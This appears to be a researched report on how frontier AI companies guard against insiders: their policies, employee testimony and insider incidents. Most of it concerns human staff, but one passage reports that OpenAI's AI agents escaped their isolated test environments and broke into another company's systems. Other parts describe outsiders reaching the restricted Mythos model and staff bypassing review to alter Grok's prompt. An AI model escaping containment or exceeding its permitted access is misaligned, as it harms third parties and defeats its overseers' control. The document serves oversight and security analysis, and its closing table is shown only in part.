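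Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took a precaution, but a company that takes it alone loses out. If one developer paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, Anthropic argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

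This argument is strongest for pauses and has some force for SL4, since security at that level would slow researchers down and a company that adopted it alone might fall behind. The argument is less convincing for controls on a chief executive. A company does not have to stop training to prevent one person from secretly changing a model or using it without a record. Most of the benefit also comes regardless of what rivals do, because the controls remove a danger inside the company. Anthropic could have promised this part of the recommendation by itself and left SL4 conditional.

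Anthropic does make some conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a model of this kind, it will require a strong argument for safety and delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

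The last of these is the most relevant to insider access. If another company found a cheap way to let researchers study a model's internals without being able to copy its weights, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match that security. But Anthropic might not find out, because companies keep the details of their security confidential. It accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these conditions holds.

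### Goals with dates

Anthropic's most important new promise about its own staff is a goal, set out in version 3.4, to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. The company would collect central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, tampering with training, and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. Anthropic (2026) gives a date of 1 January 2027 for this goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of targets.

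The policy is inconsistent about how firm the plan is. The table containing the plan says "We will", and a footnote describes that column's contents as commitments. However, the introduction says that goals in the roadmap are "not hard commitments" and that Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress. The roadmap's heading refers only to "moving toward" the desired state. The weaker reading fits more of the text, so it is safer to treat the plan as a goal.

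The promise would still be a substantial improvement if Anthropic fulfilled it. In principle, it covers every insider, including the staff who handle model weights and whom ASL-3 leaves out. Its value depends largely on what Anthropic counts as "critical" work and who can read the logs or turn off logging.

A second goal is to harden Anthropic's systems more generally against attempts to compromise its weights or training. The company has a list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own facilities. It redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

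These dates look late given Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including the logging goal, but it does not list the hardening goal, which has a target date in the middle of that year. If the forecast is right, models that can replace Anthropic's researchers might be in use before the company has finished securing them.

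A third set of goals concerns what Anthropic calls "moonshot" security research. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its old targets, lists the projects it considered in February 2026. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs. In another, everyone at the company, including researchers, would have worked with models through an interface and never with the raw weights. Both would have tested controls that security specialists recommend for protecting against insiders, and the second would have shown how much research requires direct access to the weights. Neither was among the two projects that Anthropic had started by April. Anthropic may have pursued them elsewhere in the company, but it has not made either a public goal.

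The two projects it did choose are less directly about insiders. In one, Anthropic built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, to measure how much the security would slow people down. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on the general hardening. By October, it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had given little attention to the physical security in the original plan. It has begun adding some of the controls to its working systems.

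The other project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an insider had replaced an approved model with an altered one. It would not reveal that someone had tampered with the approved model during training, because the system would then be checking for the altered weights. Anthropic says the prototype now runs on working systems. It also says a related measure, which attaches a cryptographic signature to all the text its models exchange internally, has caught one harmless fault.

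### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI takes a different approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's older Preparedness Framework still sets out its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document's two-page section on security is mostly in the present tense.

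OpenAI says it encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and restricts access to them with measures such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorised staff can use these models through an interface, and their use is rate-limited and monitored. The company regularly reviews who has permission. It screens and trains employees and contractors and looks for unusual activity on its internal systems. It also runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default.

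OpenAI's description covers most of the main types of insider control, and it is more useful than a goal in one respect. If OpenAI says that it screens its contractors and it does not, the statement is false, whereas a company that misses a goal has only fallen short. But a description of current practice is a weaker commitment than a promise about the future. OpenAI undertakes to keep the framework up to date with its policies and procedures, so it could loosen a control and then revise the description to match.

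OpenAI's wording is also loose. It lists multi-party approval as an example of an access control but does not say which actions require it. The requirement might apply to every copy of the weights or only to changes in a few settings. The company says only that it "may" monitor and log decisions to grant access through an interface. It mentions encryption in storage and in transit but not while the model is running.

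OpenAI also doesn't say which insiders its controls should be able to stop, and its framework doesn't refer to RAND's levels. Anthropic's commitment excludes staff with access to the weights, which is uncomfortable but makes the limit of the commitment clear. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's framework whether the company's protection against a rogue researcher is better or worse than Anthropic's.

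The framework covers the use of models inside the company less fully. Its process for assessing and reducing risk applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases" and only for the risk that something gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI's rules on protecting weights include unreleased models, but its risk assessment largely leaves out staff misuse of them.

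OpenAI announced further restrictions in August 2026, after AI agents in its internal tests had escaped their isolated environments and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is "further controlling access to model weights", partly in response to the incident and partly because of the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The phrase describes work in progress and does not specify who would lose access or by when.

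OpenAI estimated that its wider programme of new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some aspects of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a large increase for a company whose progress depends on computing power, and it suggests that OpenAI meant the changes seriously. But the programme includes much more use of AI models to watch other models during training and testing, so the figure is little guide to how much OpenAI devotes to restraining its own staff.

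### Numbers, deadlines and the right to amend

These promises are hard for outsiders to check because they lack numerical limits. RAND's lists include such limits, but neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework specifies how many people can access the weights, how many must approve a copy, or how much data can leave. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had one rough figure, an expectation that ASL-3 would require 5 to 10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, but version 3.4 has no equivalent.

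Numbers matter because they make a missed commitment visible. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and it later disclosed that one round in its first year under the policy had finished three days late. The delay was trivial, but anyone with the dates could identify it. The commitments to "robust controls" at Anthropic and "tightly managed" access at OpenAI set no measurable target, so nobody could show a breach in the same way.

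Security concerns partly justify keeping the details of these controls secret. Publishing detection rules would help thieves avoid them, and even the number of people with access might interest a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit. But an attacker would seem to gain little from learning that copying the weights always requires three approvals. Companies could also publish whether they had met a numerical limit without disclosing the limit.

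Secrecy also makes it harder for a company's own staff to check its work. Under earlier versions of its current policy, Anthropic promised to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In July 2026, it changed the commitment to at least 200 employees, and the rest now receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter access limits as the company grew. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also reduces the number of employees who can notice that a report is wrong, and few other people are in a position to check.

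Both companies can change their promises. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some added oversight, for example by letting the trust request an outside review of a risk report. But the process gives a leading role to the chief executive, whom the strictest recommendation is meant to restrain.

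OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. It presents important changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not clearly give either body a veto. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a weaker rule could apply for up to a month before anyone outside the company learned of it.

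Anthropic's public changelog is a safeguard. Without the old versions and the stated reasons, few outsiders would have noticed that a footnote had removed the staff who handle weights from the ASL-3 standard. But a changelog records only changes to the text, so it wouldn't show that a company had stopped reviewing who had access.

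## What have current and former employees said about security?

Employees can see what a published policy does not reveal, such as whether the company reviews who has access and how easily someone could get round its controls. Several people with inside knowledge of OpenAI have described its security in the years around and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, one of them under oath. Their accounts mostly concern code, research notes and messages. Only one has said that hundreds of staff could have taken a finished model.

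### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on a team that researched how people could understand and control advanced AI. He resigned in February 2024 and testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods OpenAI's security had holes that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. At the hearing, he said "employees" instead of "engineers" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), but the written claim is narrower and safer to rely on.

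Saunders said that hundreds of people could have got round OpenAI's controls against copying GPT-4, not that they had permission to copy it. RAND would let only 20 people copy the weights at SL3, but a company could keep its list of authorised people that short while a flaw let ten times as many take a copy. Someone has to try to break the controls to find such a flaw, because counting permissions would not reveal it.

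Saunders also gave no dates or exact number, and he did not describe the flaws or say whether anyone had used them or whether OpenAI had fixed them. He was well placed to know what he could access himself, but "hundreds of other engineers" is presumably an inference from the access his colleagues had. He was under oath, which made lying risky, but he worked on safety research and not on the security team, so he could have been mistaken. He also wanted Congress to regulate the industry, which gave him a reason to pick a striking example, but it is hard to see why he would invent one that OpenAI could have disproved.

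OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied what Saunders said about GPT-4, but it did corroborate another part of his testimony. He told the senators that departing employees had to either sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose their equity, and that they could not tell anyone they had signed. A spokesperson quoted in the Press Herald (2024) had already said that OpenAI voided its non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May 2024. This makes Saunders a more credible witness on things he saw directly, but it is not evidence about the access controls.

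His former manager, Jan Leike, also wrote on leaving OpenAI that the company should spend much more of its effort on security, along with several kinds of safety work. Leike did not describe a particular flaw, and he moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

Saunders thought the cause was a goal that OpenAI called "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it meant extra work for researchers or slowed them down. RAND's experts weighed the same trade-off when they disagreed about how many people should have access, but it is a much weaker justification for a control that exists and doesn't work.

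He asked Congress for several things:

- a clear point of contact in government for insiders with concerns, and legal protection for those who report a serious risk even if the company has broken no law;
- compulsory testing by third parties before and after a model's release, with shared results;
- an independent oversight organisation and transparency requirements.

None of these is a security standard. Outside testers who measure what a model can do would not discover that an engineer can steal it. The proposal for whistleblowers fits his evidence best, since an engineer who found such a security flaw and got no response from managers would have somewhere else to report it.

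### The 2023 intrusion

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The public learned of this in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The Times relied on two anonymous people who knew about the incident and who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

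Executives told the staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two people, the executives kept it private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another state.

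Neither reason is very convincing. Design details can be valuable to a rival even if no customer suffers. OpenAI formed its own belief about the hacker's identity, which the FBI would have been better placed to test. A private individual can also sell what they steal. In the executives' favour, they told their staff about the breach, and models were less dangerous then than they are today. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society.

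The intruder was an outsider, but any employee with access to the forum could presumably have copied the same discussions without breaking in. Most of the controls on model weights would not have applied.

The problem persisted in 2026. Independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and flaws that would have exposed internal code and users' chat logs, according to another New York Times report, published by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Their accounts are useful because they had never worked under the managers they were criticising. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' edition of the same article (2026).

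### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team as Saunders, wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights and algorithmic secrets. In a June 2024 podcast interview, described in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom called it helpful. When OpenAI had a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then "hassled leadership about security", and the leaders made clear they were very unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him an official warning and, by his account as reported by Futurism, called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive".

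OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, several months after the warning. Woo and Palazzolo, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcast that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, as NDTV also reports. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the company. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human work) by 2027 or 2028, and told him that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

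A month later, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024) quotes her statement more fully. In it, she also disputed his descriptions of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident", and said the company had dealt with the incident and reported it to the board before he joined.

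The two accounts partly agree. Aschenbrenner accepts that the shared document triggered his dismissal and claims only that the memo made the penalty harsher. OpenAI accepts that he raised concerns but denies that they contributed to his dismissal. The only public evidence on that point is his memory of what the company told him and the company's denial.

The dates are harder to reconcile. The Times says Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the 2023 breach, and interprets a remark he made on the podcast as an allusion to that breach. If OpenAI is right that it had closed the matter before he arrived, the "major security incident" that occurred a few weeks after his memo must have been a different one. Either OpenAI had another serious incident that it has not disclosed, or one of the accounts gives the events in the wrong order.

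Aschenbrenner and OpenAI both had something to gain from their accounts. In the interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel introduces him as a friend who is launching an investment firm, and the interview came out on the day Aschenbrenner published a series of essays on advanced AI. He had a commercial reason to want attention, as well as the usual reason to explain away a dismissal. OpenAI had an interest in denying that it punishes people who go to the board. Outsiders can also learn less from Aschenbrenner's general view of the company's security than from Saunders's claim, because Aschenbrenner did not publicly identify a control that failed.

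If his account of the warning is accurate, though, the company had a weakness in how it handled bad news. The board rightly questioned management, and the employee who had informed the board suffered for it. Colleagues who heard about this would hesitate to do the same.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The broadest account is a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Reuters published it on 3 November 2026, three weeks after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In their view, the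 controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

Their main example was the monorepo, a single repository in which OpenAI kept most of its code. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, which is the opposite of least privilege. The repository was so large and tangled that an insider trying to steal from it might once have given up before finding anything useful, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used services for storing code and exchanging messages.

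A third complaint, from three of the people, was that researchers' changes to the internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through a security review, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research, which one of the five people confirmed, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

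Most of this reply is compatible with the complaints. Because it refers only to "much of" the most sensitive work, some of that work could still be where any engineer with code access can read it. The reply also describes the company in November 2026, while the five people were describing practices that went back more than four years. By saying that it reviews its tools now, the company does not deny that it failed to do so earlier.

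OpenAI's actions suggest that it had a lot to fix. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) cites a similar figure from OpenAI, which said that 25% of its product engineers took part in its last "security sprint", a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. These are probably the same people, in which case the move may have been temporary. On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint with an outside security firm, Cathedral, but EconoTimes found no start date.

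It is doubtful that the old warnings led to the reassignment, because by August OpenAI was already responding to its AI agents' attack on another company. That attack would have prompted a large security effort even without the warnings.

The best documentary evidence concerns the months before that incident. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and New York Times reporters saw the messages. According to Business Standard, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, speaking anonymously, said that no new security measures followed. Their warning was about the models' behaviour, not staff access, so it does not confirm the complaints to Reuters, but the written exchange does show executives putting a release date ahead of a specific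 security concern.

### How far the accounts support one another

The claim that OpenAI put speed before security has the broadest support. Saunders made it about the period up to early 2024, and the emails show the same priority in 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, said publicly and under his own name that leaders in such a competitive field "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was explaining a choice, which may be defensible for a company that expects to fall behind if it slows down. EconoTimes, drawing on the Reuters report, adds that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit and encourage creative work.

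There is also good evidence that many employees could read technical material they did not need. The five people describe this access, and OpenAI disputes only its extent. The 2023 intrusion involved the same kind of material.

Much less evidence supports the claim about model weights. Only Saunders says that hundreds of engineers could have taken the weights, and nobody has publicly described the flaws or produced a document that records them. OpenAI's statement that the weights are not in the monorepo does not refute him, because he left more than two years before the company made it. Separate storage also would not have protected the weights if engineers could bypass its controls.

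The total number of witnesses is unclear because the five people who spoke to Reuters are anonymous. Some of them may also have been sources for earlier reports or have already spoken under their own names. People who think their employer's security is good rarely contact a journalist, and successful controls seldom make news. One exception is a 2024 phishing campaign in which a group with apparent ties to China sent OpenAI staff emails with malicious attachments. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI said its existing controls defeated the attempt. This is some evidence that the company could protect careless employees from outsiders, but it comes from the company itself and has little bearing on whether it could stop a malicious engineer.

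### Other companies

These people all spoke mainly about OpenAI, so their accounts cannot show whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI controls its staff any better. Saunders said the incentive to develop quickly applies to the whole industry, and DePue wrote about AI leaders in general, but neither described another company's access controls.

Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified at the 2024 hearing. They said that it is hard to win promotion for preventing something, because nobody can prove that it would have happened. Security teams would recognise this problem, though neither witness claimed that staff at Google or Meta could steal models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to protect them from market pressure.

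Silence from a company's staff is weak evidence that its security is good. Saunders's testimony included an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and accepted that employees should try that channel before going public. Without it, an engineer who discovers that hundreds of colleagues can copy a model has to choose between telling the managers responsible and risking a lawsuit.

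## What do the known insider incidents show?

Five incidents at four AI companies are public in enough detail to show how people got around the controls. In three, an employee took information or allegedly did so. In another, outsiders used a restricted model through a contractor, and in the fifth, staff changed a chatbot's instructions. The quality of the evidence varies widely. A jury has convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, but the criminal case against a former OpenAI engineer had not reached trial by early December 2026. Public evidence about the changes to the chatbot, xAI's Grok, comes almost entirely from the company's own statements.

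### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the networks that connect them and the software that coordinates them. From May 2022 he copied material from these documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. Over the same period he discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another.

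Google's monitoring caught Ding only after he had started uploading files again. In early December 2023, it detected an upload he had made while in China. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the earlier files. Google cut off his access on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made about 19 months before.

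Google also reviewed its security footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building on three days that December. The scans made it look as if he was at work in the United States while he was in China. A badge reader identifies only the badge, so a company needs a second check to confirm who is holding it, such as comparing the entry record with camera footage. Google apparently looked at the footage only after it began to suspect him.

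Google referred the case to law enforcement, and the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024. A grand jury then indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*, from the same office, describes a later indictment on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

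At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because Google let thousands of employees read them. The jury rejected this, but the argument should worry any company that gives its staff wide access, because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weak internal controls can therefore make a theft easier to carry out and harder to punish.

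A limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop Ding. If each of the 1,000 files had been one megabyte, they would have totaled one gigabyte. Sending them would have taken less than four days under RAND's SL4 cap for a 2-terabyte model, which is about 3.2 kilobytes a second, and Ding spread his uploads over almost a year. Least privilege would have done more, because he could only copy documents he could open.

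### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The claims below about his conduct are allegations by the FBI and prosecutors, and he has not stood trial.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan was not authorized to enter the executive conference room or attend meetings there. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that only executives and their assistants could book it. About six weeks before the alleged bugging, Alfozan asked an internal AI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where staff usually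 met outside partners. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder that would encrypt what it stored. Prosecutors have not charged her.

The FBI thinks Alfozan installed the recorder on about 28 September. Staff found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed him nearby half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Gioino says it was ten days. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board.

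OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the device came from. It reported the matter to the FBI and dismissed Alfozan, and agents arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI responded much better than it had to the 2023 intrusion, which its executives did not report to the FBI.

The November court filings make the discovery of a hidden recorder within two days look less impressive, because they suggest that the problem had lasted much longer. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and many may contain trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that he had AI-generated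 transcripts sorted by date and content, and that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government. If this is right, someone was recording at OpenAI for up to four weeks before staff noticed, and the device they found cannot account for most of the recordings.

Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement came before the November filings and does not cover research notes or business plans, so both accounts may be true.

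The alleged ties to Saudi Arabia are the most disputed part of the case. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country.

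His lawyers say he bought the ticket more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for about two months of paternity leave, and that he was weeks away from US citizenship (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete.

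Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever sum he set. On 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan put up $500,000 of the $1 million bond and three friends guaranteed the rest. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives the hearing date as 3 December.

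Whether a government was involved affects the criminal case and which of RAND's security levels the threat falls under. It matters less for judging the controls, because the alleged method was equally simple either way. OpenAI had a rule about who could use the room, but evidently nothing at the door reliably enforced it. Executives also discuss information from different projects in their meetings, so a recorder there could bypass any barriers the company had set up between its research teams.

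### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first engineers and helped develop Grok, so he too had legitimate access to valuable material. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage in late July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. He quit three days after selling about $7 million of company stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to conceal it.

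xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs. By then more than two weeks had passed and Li had left the company. The review identified who had taken what, but too late to prevent it. If xAI had blocked uploads to personal storage, or checked departing employees' logs on the day they resigned, it might have stopped the copying or at least caught it while it still had some leverage over Li.

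In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order limits the damage if he complies, but it cannot make him forget a training method, and it is hard to know whether he has kept another copy of the files. His written admission, if xAI describes it accurately, is strong evidence that he took files, but it does little to show how valuable they were.

There is even less evidence that OpenAI benefited. xAI sued OpenAI separately for allegedly poaching its staff to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a stronger version. She found that allegations of misconduct by OpenAI itself were "notably absent", according to Law360's case page, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

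### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 50 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. A small group of outsiders gained access the same day and used it regularly for the next two weeks. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information on unreleased models. The public learned of the access on 21 April from a Bloomberg report, which The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and given a live demonstration.

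One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic and had access to a vendor's computing environment. The group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they knew about Anthropic's practices partly from an earlier data leak at another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that provides AI training services.

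Anyone who guesses a restricted model's address should still have to log in with an account that has permission to use that model. The contractor's permissions, or the settings of the vendor's environment, seem to have allowed use of a model that the contractor's work did not require. That is a basic failure of least privilege, involving a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell.

While still investigating, Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access went beyond the vendor's environment. This is more reassuring about the security of the model's weights than about monitoring. The group used the model through an interface, and nobody has suggested that they copied the weights. But Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which leaves open whether its own systems had detected anything. Bloomberg reported that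 the group still had access when the story came out.

The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. That was lucky for Anthropic, since the same route would have worked for someone with worse intentions. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was that hobbyists had managed it.

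### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI twice said in 2025 that staff had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, without proper approval. In February, users noticed that Grok had orders to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at the company, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it.

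The second change, on 14 May, was more serious. Grok's account on the social network X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that someone had altered the instructions at about 3:15 a.m. California time, bypassing the company's code review. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

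Only xAI knows whether this account is complete. The company did not name the person responsible or explain how they avoided the review. Musk had often posted about the same subject, so some outsiders doubted that a rogue employee had made the change. Outsiders cannot tell from the explanation whether a junior engineer acted alone or a senior person told someone to skip the review. Requiring a second approval helps in the first case but may fail in the second, because a subordinate may not feel able to refuse.

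These are the only two incidents here in which an insider changed a model's behaviour, and they were easy to catch. Millions of people could see Grok's answers, and xAI could undo the damage by restoring a few lines of text. The speed with which users spotted the changes therefore does not indicate how quickly a company would notice a backdoor.

Better review would also not have prevented every such failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI attributed to its own faulty update rather than to an unauthorised change by an employee.

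### The five incidents compared

| Incident | Access held | What failed | What worked | Who noticed, and when | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted) | Engineer, with legitimate access to the documents | Monitoring missed a year of uploads; badge readers did not check identity | Alert on a later upload; stored logs and footage | Google, about 19 months after the first upload | Law enforcement |
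| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Engineer, with no authority to enter the room | Nothing reliably kept him out; no camera inside | Staff found the device; footage and logs pointed to him | Staff, two days after installation but up to four weeks after the first recording | FBI |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Engineer, with legitimate access to work on Grok | Nothing blocked copying to personal storage | Routine log review | xAI, more than two weeks after the copying | A civil court |
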